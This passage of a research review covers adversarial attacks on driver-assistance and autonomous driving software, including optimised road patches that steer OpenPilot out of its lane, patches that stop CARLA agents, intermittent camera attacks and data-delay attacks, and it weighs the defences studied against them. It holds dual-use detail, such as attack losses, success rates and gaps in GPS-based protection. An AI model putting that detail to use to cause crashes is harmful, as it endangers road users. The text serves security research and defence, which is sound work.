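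The patch does not change during the drive, so the attack is not adaptive. It can still have a similar effect to an adaptive attack because the attacker calculated the car's reactions in advance.

### How quickly the car left its lane

The main test used 40 ten-second clips from recorded drives in California, half on highways and half on local roads. The researchers tried to steer the car once to the left and once to the right in each clip, which gave 80 scenarios. An attack counted as successful if it moved the car to the edge of its lane within 2.5 seconds. The patch was tested at three levels of visibility. The faintest pattern succeeded in 97.5% of scenarios and the other two in 100%. Successful attacks took about 0.9 seconds on average. OpenPilot received some 18 new camera frames in that time, but the patch had distorted those too.

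The 2.5-second limit represents an average driver's reaction time. It comes from California's handbook for commercial drivers, which allows 1.75 seconds to notice and recognise a hazard and at least 0.75 seconds to act. A driver who reacted only when the car began to swerve would usually be too late to keep it in its lane. A driver might notice the patch earlier, so Sato and colleagues also showed 100 people images of the road and asked whether they would take over. With the two fainter patterns, fewer than 15% said they would do so 2.5 seconds before the car was due to leave its lane, about the same share as for a plain patch. People may behave differently in a moving car than in an online survey.

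The researchers compared their method with two simpler attacks, using road areas of different lengths. One used expectation over transformation on a single frame, and the other painted a straight white line across the lane. The table gives the share of scenarios in which each attack succeeded.

| Attack | 12 m | 18 m | 24 m | 36 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch optimised over the predicted approach | 66% | 83% | 91% | 100% |
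| Patch optimised over random views of one frame | 0% | 9% | 21% | 50% |
| Painted white line | 3% | 14% | 31% | 54% |

Sato and colleagues attributed the advantage to predicting the car's movement. The comparison doesn't fully establish this, because the single-frame patch not only ignored the car's reaction but was also optimised on one frame instead of the whole approach. Testing a patch optimised over every frame of the approach, but with random shifts instead of predicted ones, would have separated the two effects.

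Other results suggest that the prediction did not have to be exact. The researchers started the car at 27 positions, from almost the left edge of the lane to almost the right, and the same patches still succeeded in at least 88% of cases. They also added random errors to the car's movement, and 95% of attacks succeeded even when these errors put the car an average of 1 m from its predicted position. This second result is harder to interpret because random errors can themselves push a car over the line, and the attacks succeeded slightly sooner with large errors than with small ones.

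The network's memory did not prevent the attack either. Every version of OpenPilot that the group tested passed information from one frame to the next. The oldest used a simple design that gives most weight to recent frames, and the newest used one that can retain information for longer. Patches made for each of these two versions succeeded against that version in all scenarios, in almost the same time. A patch made for one version worked on another in 63% of cases on average.

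### Tests in a simulator, on a miniature road and in a real car

In the 80 scenarios, the researchers evaluated the patches with the same motion model and image-shifting method they had used to design them. They also ran an independent closed-loop test in LGSVL, a driving simulator that rendered each new image from the car's actual position. They tested a highway with a concrete barrier beside the lane and a local road with an oncoming truck. On each road, they started the car from 18 positions, ten times per position.

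In every run, the car first steered toward the middle of the lane, correcting its real starting offset. When the patch began to take effect, the same feedback loop made the car follow the false lane out of its own lane and into the barrier or the truck. The attack took 0.97 seconds on the highway and 1.36 seconds on the local road. Without a patch, the largest deviation in a run averaged no more than 1.8 cm. This patch was 70 m long, about twice the length of the longest patches in the main test.

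To test whether the pattern would still work after being printed and filmed, the researchers built a paper road at one-twelfth scale and filmed it with OpenPilot's camera. They designed the patch to produce a steering angle of 23.4 degrees to the left, and the actual angle was 24.5 degrees. The system steered 0.9 degrees to the right without the patch. With the patch in place, the angle stayed between 20 and 25 degrees under 12 lighting conditions and between 23 and 26 degrees from 45 camera positions. The camera was on a tripod, so steering did not change its view.

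The last test used a real Toyota Camry at about 45 km/h, with cardboard boxes just outside its lane. The car hit the boxes in all ten runs with the attack and in none of the ten without it. Its automatic emergency braking never activated. The collision warning sounded in five runs, on average 0.46 seconds before impact. The lane-departure warning never sounded because it relied on the same lane detection as the steering.

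For safety, the researchers ran this test without a patch on the road, replacing the network's output with a sequence of false lanes recorded in the simulator. The Camry's real camera images therefore could not correct the error. The test is good evidence that the car's other safety features would not have prevented the crash, but it does not show whether the car could have recovered using new camera images. The simulator provides the best evidence on that question, and Sato and colleagues acknowledged that they had not driven a real car over a real patch.

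### Using uncertainty in planning and control

The group tested five simple image filters as defences, including JPEG compression, blurring and added noise. At settings that did not disturb normal driving, the attack still succeeded in 99 to 100% of cases. Stronger filtering stopped more attacks but also made the car leave its lane when there was no patch.

In *End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering*, Jiao, Liang and colleagues (2021) accepted that the patch would distort the network's output and instead changed how the planner and controller used it. The team included three of the patch's designers.

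The network's confidence dropped sharply as the car approached a patch, but stayed fairly steady on a clean road or with ineffective patterns. OpenPilot already responded to lower confidence in the two lane lines by giving more weight to the predicted path. This unintentionally helped the attacker, because the patch also bent that path.

The new system estimates how far each point on a lane line could be from its true position. The estimate has two parts. Data uncertainty covers noise in the image, and the network produces this figure itself. Model uncertainty covers situations unlike the training data. To measure it, the system runs the network T = 20 times on the same frame, switching off a random selection of its units each time, and calculates how much the answers differ:

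σ²(total) = σ²(data) + (1/T) Σ (μₜ − μ̄)²

Here μₜ is the position of the point in run t, and μ̄ is its average over all runs. The whole process still runs at about 20 frames a second.

When confidence falls below a threshold, the system moves both lane lines inward by the estimated uncertainty σ. Uncertainty grows with distance, so the space between the lines narrows to a rough triangle ahead of the car. The planner calculates a cautious path from these lines, giving more weight to the less uncertain one. It then mixes this path with OpenPilot's original path, increasing the cautious path's share as confidence falls. The controller penalises movement toward the narrowed lines, and the car brakes hard if it is going too fast.

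The system also stores the results from the last seven frames, which cover 0.35 seconds, and uses the most confident of them when the current result falls below the threshold. This should work well against a brief disturbance. However, the original attack needed about 0.9 seconds, and all seven stored results are distorted once the patch has affected the network for 0.35 seconds. Using the stored results reduced the deviation further in a test on recorded highway images, but it can only delay a sustained attack.

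Jiao and colleagues tested the complete system in closed loop in LGSVL at 20 m/s. They placed patches at three positions along the road and varied how much of each patch's area the attacker could alter, from 25 to 100%. Unmodified OpenPilot moved 0.8 to 1.2 m off course, enough to leave a highway lane. The modified system moved 0.1 to 0.4 m off course, a reduction of 55 to 91% depending on the patch. That would keep the car in a highway lane, but 0.4 m would still take it over the line in the 2.7 m lane that Sato and colleagues used for local roads. The results do not separate the effect of braking from that of the new path.

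None of the reported tests included an attacker who knew about the defence. Jiao and colleagues varied the position and altered area of the patches, but generated them with the original method, which aimed only to bend the path. The confidence score that triggers the defence comes from the network under attack. An attacker with access to that network could look for a pattern that bends the detected lane while keeping confidence high, so the system might never switch to its cautious path. That extra requirement might weaken the attack, but only a test could show by how much. The defence also creates another risk, because a pattern that only lowered the network's confidence could make the car brake hard on a highway.

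### Newer versions of OpenPilot

In a later study of OpenPilot, *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) re-examined several attacks and defences on Supercombo, the network that detects lanes and other vehicles. They attacked its estimate of the distance to the car ahead but did not test lane centring. The strongest attack added an average of 34 m to the estimate when the car was within 20 m, while random noise added 0.3 m.

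One defence, randomly resizing and padding the image, cut this error from 34 m to 5 m, but it also made the network place cars 60 to 80 m away more than 20 m too close, which could cause needless braking. Another, cleaning the image with a diffusion model (a type of image generator), also reduced the error to about 5 m, but took one to two seconds per image. OpenPilot's camera would have supplied 20 to 40 new frames in that time. All these tests were open-loop, using recorded video.

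Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, ran a closed-loop test of OpenPilot 0.9.7 in the MetaDrive simulator. They imitated a road patch by adding a 3% error to the curve that the network set for the car to follow. All 120 runs ended with the car out of its lane or in a collision with a vehicle beside it. Without an attack, 12 of 120 runs ended in an accident, ten of them in a scenario where the car ahead suddenly stopped. OpenPilot received new images as the simulated car moved, but the researchers added the error regardless of what those images contained. The experiment therefore measured the consequences of a working patch, but did not test whether a patch would work on the newer network.

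Those consequences depended heavily on the driver's reaction time. A simulated driver who reacted in 2.5 seconds prevented 48% of the accidents caused by the steering error, and one who reacted in 1 second prevented 78%. Emergency braking prevented about 40%, with or without its own sensor. When the attack instead falsified the distance to the car ahead, emergency braking prevented every accident if it had its own sensor, but only 19% if it used the falsified distance. The separate sensor helped against this attack but not against the steering error because it measures the distance to the car ahead, not the position of the lane.

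In *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested OpenPilot in closed loop in CARLA with marks that nobody had optimised, such as tyre marks, shadows and road damage. They counted a failure when the car moved more than 0.285 m sideways within 2.5 seconds, the limit that Sato and colleagues had set for local roads. Road damage caused failures in 92% of frames, and in one scenario with tyre marks the car hit a wall. However, moving 0.285 m sideways does not take a car out of a wider lane, and the study did not report a failure rate on the same roads without the marks or state which version of OpenPilot it used.

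OpenPilot has changed a great deal since the original attack. *Lao Siji* (2026), which adapts the recent OpenPilot model Cinque to follow a navigation route, describes a network with about 380 million parameters, compared with about 4 million in the 2019 version. It plans from eight pairs of images taken at 0.2-second intervals. This gives it 1.4 seconds of history, more than the 0.9 seconds that the original attack took, so images from before the patch took effect could still be available when the car reached the edge of its lane. None of these later studies drove a recent OpenPilot model over an optimised road patch in closed loop, so it is not known whether the model would use those images to resist the attack.

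## Patches against complete driving agents: stopping works, steering is overruled

When the road patch misled OpenPilot, the software had no other information about where its lane was. Many research planners also receive a route, a list of GPS positions the car should pass, and some use it to check the path their neural network outputs. Wong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, tested whether a patch could still stop such a car or steer it out of its lane.

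Wong and colleagues attacked three open-source entries from the CARLA Leaderboard, a competition in which teams submit complete driving agents. An agent consists of a neural network plus the controller and hand-written rules that turn its output into steering, throttle and brake commands. Many earlier studies tested attacks on a network alone, so they could not show whether errors in its output would still affect the car's driving once the controller and rules had processed them. Wong and colleagues ran the agents with the teams' submitted weights, code and settings, and altered them only afterwards to find out why some attacks had failed.

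### The agents and their GPS rule

*Trajectory-guided Control Prediction for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (Wu, Yan and colleagues, 2022) describes TCP, which drives with one front camera. One branch of its network produces four waypoints half a second apart, and PID controllers convert these into commands much as in TransFuser. Another branch predicts the commands directly, and the agent combines the two results. *NEAT* (Chitta, Prakash and Geiger, 2021) describes an agent that also produces four waypoints, but from three cameras that together cover 180 degrees. Both networks plan from the current camera images, without earlier frames.

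Chen, Koltun and Krähenbühl (2021), in *Learning to drive from a world on rails*, instead trained the Rails network to choose directly among 28 actions. Of these, 27 combine a steering angle with a throttle setting, and one brakes. Rails receives commands such as "turn right" but no GPS route. The three agents also differed in quality, with TCP scoring 69.7 out of 100 on the Leaderboard in May 2022, Rails 31.4 and NEAT 21.8.

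TCP and NEAT each have a rule that can replace the network's steering direction. NEAT compares the direction of the network's waypoint closest to 4 m away with the direction of the next GPS point on the route. The car steers toward the GPS point if the two directions differ by more than a set threshold or if the GPS point requires the smaller turn. For example, if the GPS point lies straight ahead and a patch makes the network aim 20 degrees to the left, the car steers straight ahead. TCP has a similar rule with its own settings.

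### What the attacker knew and tried to achieve

The attack is white-box only for the network that processes the camera images. The attacker does not know the controller or the rules and cannot alter the GPS or lidar data. The patch may lie on the road or hang on a sign or building, but it stays the same once in place. It doesn't need to be inconspicuous, because nobody in the car is watching the road.

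Wong and colleagues defined an attack loss A for each aim and searched for the pattern that made A as small as possible. For a network that outputs commands, the losses were:

stopping: A = 1 − b

steering: A = δ(v − v\*)² + ε(s − s\*)²

Here b is the brake command, from 0 to 1, v is the speed and s the steering, and v\* and s\* are the values that the attacker wants. The weights δ and ε determine how much speed and steering count. For a network that outputs waypoints, the stopping loss was the sum of their squared distances from the car:

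stopping: A = Σ (xᵢ² + yᵢ²)

The car is at (0, 0), so a plan with all its waypoints there is a plan to stay put. The steering loss for waypoints compared the length and direction of the planned path with the attacker's chosen values.

The team tested two places in Town 2, one of CARLA's urban maps. On a straight road, they tried to stop the car in some runs and to steer it left into the opposing lane in others. At a right-hand bend, they tried to make it accelerate straight ahead and miss the turn. With no patch present, all three agents drove through both places without an infraction.

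To prepare the patches, Wong and colleagues drove each agent through the straight road five times and the bend eight times, then inserted candidate patterns into the recorded images with the correct size and perspective. For the steering attacks, they added later parts of the route as the patch began to work on the earlier part, because the car has to start deviating early. The researchers who attacked OpenPilot had also calculated how their attack would change the car's view. Wong and colleagues don't describe doing this, so their steering patches may have been weaker than they could have been once the car left its normal path.

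### All three cars stopped

On the straight road, a patch stopped TCP, NEAT and Rails, and none of them completed the route. For TCP, the researchers also tried a patch of random noise and an optimised patch that ignored the simulator's lighting and the camera's limited resolution. The car drove on in both cases, so an unusual object on the road was not enough to stop it. They repeated the TCP tests three times with the same results.

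The successful patches worked partly because the team eventually switched off CARLA's lighting effects on them, after the simulated daylight bleached their colours. The team also varied the patches' brightness, contrast and colour slightly during optimisation to compensate for the remaining differences. A printed patch's appearance would change more in real sun and shade.

Replanning did not end these stops, partly because a car stopped in front of a patch gets almost the same image in every cycle. A network without memory therefore keeps producing almost the same plan. In the toy model, this means the false reading b stays fixed. A swerving car, by contrast, sees the patch from a new angle in the next frame.

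Some agents can recover from this. Wu and colleagues note that agents with lidar, such as TransFuser, usually creep forward after a long stop if nothing is in the way. TCP has only a single camera, so it has no second sensor to check whether the road is clear.

### Why the steering attacks failed

At first, every steering patch failed. Wong and colleagues then compared where the network aimed with the steering command that reached the wheels. On the straight road, the patch made TCP's network aim left, but the agent sent no left-turning commands. At the bend, the patches made both TCP's and NEAT's networks aim for a weaker right turn, but the steering commands stayed close to normal.

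A stronger patch might still have succeeded, so the researchers bypassed the patch and replaced the network's aim with a constant left turn. The car still stayed in its lane, because the agent discarded the false direction and steered by the GPS point. In the toy model, a constant error like this took the car over the line.

This test comes close to an upper limit on what a camera patch could do at these places, but falls short because a constant turn is a crude error that NEAT's rule easily detects. A smaller error might stay below the threshold, particularly at a bend, where a turn slightly weaker than the GPS point requires would pass both of the rule's conditions. Wong and colleagues suggest that future studies should include attackers who know an agent's code and settings.

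The researchers next disabled TCP's rules and put the patch back, and this time the car left its lane. It still received a new image every cycle, but each one contained the patch, so later plans repeated the error instead of correcting it.

TCP's network also received the next GPS point as an input. The patch overcame that information when the network combined it with the image, but not when a separate rule compared it with the network's output. The stage at which an agent uses a second source of information may therefore matter as much as whether it has one.

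#### NEAT without its rules

NEAT gave a less tidy result. With its rules disabled, it still turned right at the bend despite the patch. Wong and colleagues thought that the PID controller was the likely reason. Such a controller calculates the steering from the aim angle e in three parts:

steering = K_P × (current e) + K_I × (accumulated e) + K_D × (change in e)

The middle term carries information from earlier cycles, so a brief change in the network's aim has less effect than a lasting one. When the researchers disabled the rules and inserted a constant false angle, the controller passed it on and the car left its lane.

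But the controller is probably not the whole explanation. TCP took its controller settings from NEAT, according to Wu and colleagues, with K_P = 0.75, K_I = 0.75 and K_D = 0.3 for steering, yet it left its lane under the patch once its rules were off. A simpler possibility is that the patch changed NEAT's aim too little, since the network still aimed to the right, only less sharply. NEAT also calculates each waypoint nine times from slightly different starting points and averages the results, which might reduce an error, although nobody tested this.

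Some of the gap that Wong and colleagues found between the direction of the waypoints and the final steering could come from TCP's second branch, which outputs commands directly. In the version that Wu and colleagues entered in the Leaderboard, the agent averages the steering of the two branches on straight roads and uses only the direct commands once it has been turning for a while. Wong and colleagues did not report the direct commands separately. The change in outcome when they disabled the rules is therefore better evidence that the rules mattered.

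The study reports only a stopping attack on Rails. A steering attack would have been a useful comparison, because Rails has neither a GPS rule nor a PID controller that follows waypoints. If a patch had steered Rails out of its lane, that would have strengthened the case that these components block steering attacks in the other agents.

#### Places where no steering patch could work

Wong and colleagues also examined the Leaderboard's routes and concluded that TCP's GPS rules alone make steering attacks impossible at 30% or more of the locations in Town 2. The software would ignore the false direction there, whatever the patch looked like.

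The other 70% are not necessarily vulnerable, because the controller, the second branch or the network itself might still keep the car in its lane there. The team did not test this by placing patches across the town, or explain in detail what distinguishes the protected places. The rules depend on how far the network's direction deviates and how far away the GPS point is, so protection should vary along a road. If a rule applied only within 10 m of a GPS point and the points were 30 m apart, it would cover a third of the road. An attacker who can choose where to put a patch would look for the gaps, so a town's average coverage is a poor guide to the risk at the worst location.

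### Why a false stop is easier to cause than a false turn

The GPS route blocked the steering attacks because a left turn on a straight road contradicts it. It was of no use against the stopping attacks because the route doesn't show whether the car can safely proceed, and there may be a good reason to stop anywhere along it, such as a pedestrian or a red light.

The agents also brake easily by design. When TCP's two branches disagree about the brake, the Leaderboard version uses the higher value, so an attacker needs to mislead only one of them. NEAT brakes if its waypoints are too close together. It also uses the camera images to check a grid of 512 points ahead and to the right, and brakes if the network labels even one of them as a red light. Wong and colleagues targeted the waypoints, not this check, but a camera error here could also stop the car without confirmation from another sensor.

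These agents tend to stop too often even when nobody attacks them. In the Leaderboard figures that Wu and colleagues collected, TCP got stuck 0.56 times per kilometre, Rails 0.47 times and NEAT 5.2 times. Part of the cause is the inertia problem, which also affects TransFuser.

Uncertainty can slow a car as well. In *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models*, Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger (2023) found that the driver TransFuser imitated used only four target speeds (0, 7, 18 and 29 km/h), while TransFuser used the whole range from 0 to 29. When it was unsure whether to go or stop, it planned an intermediate speed. TCP and NEAT also express speed through waypoints and may do the same. However, confusion alone did not stop TCP in Wong's test, since random noise had no effect on the car.

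Steering attacks are harder than stopping attacks because the error must be in a particular direction and must persist as the view changes, long enough to overcome a controller that partly averages over time. Wong and colleagues used two patches for each steering attack and a single, smaller one for each stopping attack.

Stopping is usually less dangerous than driving into oncoming traffic, but a car that stops on an open road for no visible reason may be hit from behind, and an attacker could use a patch to hold it at a chosen place. The study counted an attack as successful if the car failed to complete its route. It did not measure either danger.

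Designers could also use a second source to prevent false stops, by letting the car move when lidar shows an empty road. But lidar cannot detect whether a light is red, and overruling a justified stop could kill someone. Overruling a strange steering command in favour of the planned route is safer, at least when the route is accurate. This difference in risk is a good reason to expect the same asymmetry in other agents, although Wong and colleagues demonstrated it in only two.

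### The price of relying on the route

A GPS point is a crude guide to steering. On Leaderboard routes the points are about 30 m apart on average and up to 50 m at most, and a straight line to a point beyond a bend cuts across the inside of the bend. Jaeger and colleagues showed that, at night in a town not used in training, TCP and TransFuser both planned paths that veered toward the next point instead of following the street, and drove into the opposing lane.

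Wong and colleagues cite this work as evidence that GPS-based rules can cause errors in normal driving. Jaeger and colleagues were studying a behavior the networks had learned, not a hand-written rule. In their training data, the car always passed through the GPS points, so the networks learned to head for the nearest one in unfamiliar situations. The comparison is still fair, because a rule that steers straight toward the same point has the same geometric problem.

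Steering toward GPS points also had a large benefit. Jaeger and colleagues trained one version of TransFuser with GPS points and another with only commands such as "turn left". The version with GPS points completed 84% of its routes on average, compared with 56% for the other. It never took a wrong turn or strayed more than 30 m from its lane, while the other did so 0.86 times per kilometre. When the researchers forced models with GPS points out of their lane, the new plans led back toward the nearest point. Much of these agents' apparent ability to recover using new camera images may therefore come from the GPS points.

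Jaeger and colleagues reduced TransFuser's collisions with fixed objects from 1.04 to 0.55 per kilometre by changing the part that converts image features into a path, so that it kept more information about where things were. Adding training images from displaced and rotated cameras then reduced collisions to 0.10 per kilometre. The improved model still used GPS points but relied less on driving straight towards them.

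A GPS rule also doesn't guarantee good lane keeping. On the Leaderboard's secret routes, NEAT committed 2.7 off-road infractions per kilometre without any attack. Wong's tests took place in a town used to train both NEAT and TCP, at two places where the agents already drove well. The rules may protect less on unfamiliar roads, where the network's output differs from the route more often even without an attack.

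This protection depends on accurate GPS positions and maps. In CARLA, the points lie exactly in the middle of the lane, and Jaeger and colleagues caution that real roads may not offer such accuracy. If a point 10 m ahead is 1 m too far to the left, its direction is wrong by almost 6 degrees. If an attacker could falsify the car's position, the rule would make the agent discard a correct path from the camera in favour of a false one. Gao and colleagues saw a related effect in their model, which followed a displaced route more closely after training to recover from pushes.

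Adding modules to an agent does not make it safer if they all depend on the same camera. A University of Waterloo thesis, *Adversarial Robustness of Modular Autonomous Driving Agents for Lane Keeping*, examines an agent in which one network finds the lane and another calculates the steering from the lane and the camera image. According to its abstract, perturbations can enter at several points in such a chain and spread to the controls. The GPS rule in TCP and NEAT helped because the patch could not affect the GPS data. Designers can also build in this protection deliberately by cross-checking sensors.

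The agents date from 2021 and 2022, and newer planners may have different rules or none. TCP has remained in use for research, and *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) adopted it as a base model. TCP resisted steering attacks that used a fixed patch, but the later JackZebra attack hijacked a TCP agent by changing what the camera saw as the car responded.

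## Attacks that touch only some camera frames or delay the data

The patches in Wong's tests appeared in every new image while the car was near them, but an attacker who interferes with the camera itself can switch the attack on and off. The planner then gets accurate frames between the attacked ones, and the toy model predicts that these reduce the error roughly in proportion to how rare the attacked frames are. Sahu and colleagues collected data relevant to this prediction by varying the attack interval, the number of simulation steps from one attacked frame to the next.

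### Three camera attacks at three intervals

The experiment used TransFuser and InterFuser, two published CARLA agents that combine cameras with lidar. InterFuser also maps nearby objects and passes its plan through a safety controller, which makes it more cautious. Each agent drove one 1,130 m route through dense traffic in Town 1, at 20 steps a second.

The researchers simulated three attacks on the camera images. The first blurs the picture, imitating sound waves that disturb the motion sensors in a camera's image stabiliser. The second adds coloured stripes, imitating electromagnetic interference in the camera's circuits, and they tested it at three strengths. The third adds faint patterns that make object detectors report objects that aren't there. Its weaker version changes each colour value by at most 4 levels, and its stronger version by at most 8.

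The attack intervals were 1, 4 and 11 steps. At the longest interval, ten accurate frames followed each bad one, and the attack occurred about twice a second. The attack affected only the cameras.

### The driving score

CARLA's driving score multiplies the percentage of the route that the car completes, R, by an infraction penalty, P:

driving score = R × P

P = 0.5^a × 0.6^b × 0.65^c × 0.7^d × 0.8^e

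Here a, b and c count the collisions with pedestrians, vehicles and fixed objects, and d and e count the red lights and stop signs that the car ran. With blur at every eleventh step, TransFuser completed the route but had two collisions. Its penalty was 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so its score was 100 × 0.36 = 36. With blur at every fourth step, it had three collisions and scored 18, which is consistent with hitting two vehicles and a pedestrian.

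A low score does not always mean dangerous driving. With the strongest interference applied at every step, TransFuser committed no infractions but got stuck after 0.26% of the route, about 3 m, and scored 0.26.

Without an attack, TransFuser had a driving score of 100 and InterFuser 74. InterFuser had no infractions, but drove so cautiously that it ran out of time. TransFuser averaged 0.23 m from the lane centre and InterFuser 0.14 m. The table gives the driving score for each attack, followed by the average distance from the lane centre in metres.

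| Agent and attack | Every step | Every 4th step | Every 11th step |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransFuser, blur | 0.1 (1.47) | 18 (0.13) | 36 (0.22) |
| TransFuser, weaker ghost objects | 23 (0.20) | 1 (0.38) | 60 (0.14) |
| TransFuser, stronger ghost objects | 5 (0.26) | 22 (0.15) | 60 (0.16) |
| TransFuser, low interference | 13 (0.29) | 13 (0.16) | 60 (0.21) |
| TransFuser, medium interference | 70 (0.09) | 100 (0.18) | 22 (0.18) |
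| TransFuser, high interference | 0.3 (1.04) | 100 (0.17) | 22 (0.19) |
| InterFuser, blur | 1.5 (5.13) | 26 (0.10) | 70 (0.19) |
| InterFuser, weaker ghost objects | 70 (0.11) | 70 (0.16) | 42 (0.15) |
| InterFuser, stronger ghost objects | 50 (0.19) | 35 (0.13) | 42 (0.10) |
| InterFuser, low interference | 70 (0.12) | 100 (0.09) | 60 (0.18) |
| InterFuser, medium interference | 100 (0.19) | 42 (0.14) | 70 (0.09) |
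| InterFuser, high interference | 60 (0.11) | 13 (0.26) | 100 (0.11) |

### Lane keeping recovered, but collisions continued

The lane deviations agree with the toy model. Blur at every step took both cars far off course. TransFuser had 11 collisions, ran three red lights and got stuck after 65% of the route, while InterFuser got stuck after 9%. When three frames in four were accurate, both cars kept to their lanes as well as without an attack. In 11 of TransFuser's 12 runs with an intermittent attack, its average deviation was no larger than in its unattacked run.

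Accurate frames may not fully explain this result. Both agents also received GPS points, which the attack did not change. Jaeger and colleagues found that these points help a car return to its lane. An average over the whole drive would also hide a short swerve.

The driving scores do not show the same recovery. Of the 24 runs with an intermittent attack, 20 had at least one collision or red-light violation, and TransFuser collided in all six of its runs with an attack at every eleventh step. Sahu and colleagues concluded that intermittent perturbations are enough to cause catastrophic failures.

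Dilution may protect steering better than it prevents collisions, because a steering error can average out over many frames, but a car that pulls out in front of another cannot undo the move. Sadeghi and colleagues caused such a crash with a single missed detection. On the other hand, one bad frame controls the car for only a twentieth of a second. Even full braking at 8 m/s² changes the car's speed by 0.4 m/s in that time, and the next ten frames can correct it.

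### One route and apparently one run

Sahu and colleagues do not state how many times they ran each setting. The collision counts are whole numbers and the scores follow exactly from them, which suggests they ran each setting once.

A single run is weak evidence, because TransFuser often collides without any attack. The route comes from Longest6, a benchmark of 36 routes. When Chitta and colleagues tested the unattacked model on it, the model scored 47 on average and hit 2.45 vehicles per kilometre. If those collisions were evenly spread, the model would complete 1,130 m without a collision only about 6% of the time. But a few routes with difficult merges accounted for many of the collisions, so this route may be an easy one, and we can't tell from one clean drive whether it was easy or the model was lucky.

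Scores also vary a great deal between repeated runs. When Chitta and colleagues evaluated the same trained network three times, its average scores over 36 routes were 59, 44 and 45. The score on a single route can vary far more, because one vehicle collision lowers it from 100 to 60.

The results also suggest chance, because more frequent attacks did not always do more damage. High interference at every fourth step did TransFuser no harm, but at every eleventh step the car had three collisions. The weaker ghost attack did more damage at every fourth step than at every step. InterFuser scored 100 in three attacked runs, better than its score without an attack. Sahu and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on whether the stripes or ghosts happen to cover something important. That may be true, but ordinary variation between runs would produce the same pattern.

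They also point out that a slight change in one control command can alter the rest of the drive, including how the surrounding traffic behaves. Each attacked car therefore met different traffic from the unattacked one, which may have caused some collisions that had little to do with the attack. Repeating the drives with a harmless change to one frame in 11 would show how often this happens.

The experiment shows that continuous blur is disastrous for both agents. Blur is the only attack for which each increase in the interval raised both agents' scores, as dilution would predict. The claim that two bad frames a second cause catastrophic failure remains unproven.

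Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *ARB4WM*, also varied the interval between attacked frames. They repeated each test more, averaging 20 runs per setting, but used simulated robots instead of cars. The attacked agents build up a memory of the scene from successive images. For the most robust agent, five optimised attacks on every frame lowered the score, which ranges from 0 to 1, by an average of 0.40 compared with random noise on the same frames. The average loss was 0.18 when the attacks hit every second frame, 0.02 for every fourth and 0.01 for every sixth.

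Halving the number of bad frames roughly halved the loss, as in the toy model, but attacking one frame in four caused far less than a quarter of the full loss. The researchers think frequent accurate images correct the agent's memory. These tasks contain no traffic, so a small error lowers the score slightly instead of causing a crash.

### A detector that compares cameras and frames

Sahu and colleagues also built a detector, AD², that looks for two kinds of inconsistency. Images from TransFuser's three cameras should agree where their views overlap. Successive images from the same camera should also agree, because little changes in a twentieth of a second.

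The detector takes the current images from three cameras and the three images from the previous time step. A small network compresses each image into 64 numbers. One attention module then compares the compressed images across the three cameras, and another compares them across the two time steps. A final layer labels the current images as clean, blurred, ghosted or affected by interference.

The researchers trained the detector on 11,210 samples from one route and tested it on 4,450 from another. Some samples paired a clean frame with an attacked one, as happens in an intermittent attack. The detector labelled every test sample correctly. It took 0.16 milliseconds per sample on a graphics card, a negligible part of the 50 milliseconds between steps. An earlier detector, CyberDet, was 98.1% accurate, took 0.26 milliseconds and was about 20 times larger.

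The detector raised no false alarms on 1,780 clean samples, but that result is statistically compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 0.17%. Because the detector would run 20 times a second, that rate would mean one false alarm about every 30 seconds. That would be far too many if each alarm made the car stop, which is one of the responses the researchers propose. They did not connect the detector to a driving agent, so the effect of such a response on safety is unknown.

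The test also used the same three attacks as the training. When the researchers tried to find attacked images by how unusual they were, without training on examples, only the blurred ones stood out. A new kind of attack might therefore escape the detector.

They did not test an attacker who knew about the detector. They argue that evading it would require very precise sound or electromagnetic patterns, which background noise would make hard to produce. This argument is reasonable for blur and interference, but it doesn't apply to the ghost-object attack, which alters the digital image directly.

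### Old data in place of new

Replanning needs data that is both recent and accurate. A genuine image from half a second ago has no stripes or strange patterns, but it shows the car and the traffic in their old positions.

In the toy model, a delay of n cycles means that the sensors report e(t − n) instead of e(t). The false part of the reading is then:

b(t) = e(t − n) − e(t)

If the car has been driving steadily, the old and new readings are the same and b is zero, so a delay does harm only when something is changing. Suppose every reading is ten cycles old, with k = 0.2 and ten cycles a second, and a gust pushes the car 1 m to the left. For one second the readings still show the car in the middle of its lane, so the planner does nothing. It then steers right, and keeps doing so for a second after the car has crossed the middle. The car ends up 1.6 m to the right 2.5 seconds after the push,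 then 2.4 m to the left two seconds later, and the swings keep growing. They would die out if the correction were gentler, with k below about 0.15.

Earlier work mostly measured how delays affect perception. In *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues (2025) studied software that pairs camera images with lidar scans by their time stamps, without checking whether the contents match. Delaying the lidar by one frame, about a tenth of a second, cut one detector's average precision for cars from 84 to 10, while delaying its camera had almost no effect.

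A tracker, by contrast, lost 73% of its tracking accuracy when only the camera was delayed by three frames, but just 1.4% when the camera and lidar were both delayed by five frames. Random delays of up to five frames in both sensors cut accuracy by 60.5%. The tracker could apparently cope with old data as long as the camera and lidar data came from the same moment.

The group also demonstrated the attack in a driving simulator with Autoware, an open-source driving system. In one scenario the car hit an oncoming truck, and in another it braked for a vehicle that had already passed. These were single demonstrations, without collision rates.

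### A learned attacker with a limited budget

In *STA*, Xiong and Chang (2026) trained an attacker to choose when to delay a car's data and which data to delay. The attacker could act in at most 30 steps of an episode, which lasted at most 50 steps. Each time, it could replace either the camera image or the numerical data (the car's speed and route waypoints), but not both, with the version from ten steps earlier.

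The effect of such a replacement depends on two things, according to the paper's analysis:

change in action ≈ J × (z(t − 10) − z(t))

Here z is the policy's compressed version of the chosen input, and J measures how strongly the policy's commands respond to that input. The attacker should therefore delay an input that the car depends on heavily, at a moment when that input has changed a lot, such as when the car is braking for a car ahead rather than cruising on an empty road.

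The attacker is a neural network that learns from experience. At each step it receives the car's current data, the command the car would give if nobody interfered, and the number of attacks left. It then decides whether to attack and which input to delay. It gets a reward only when a collision follows within a set number of steps.

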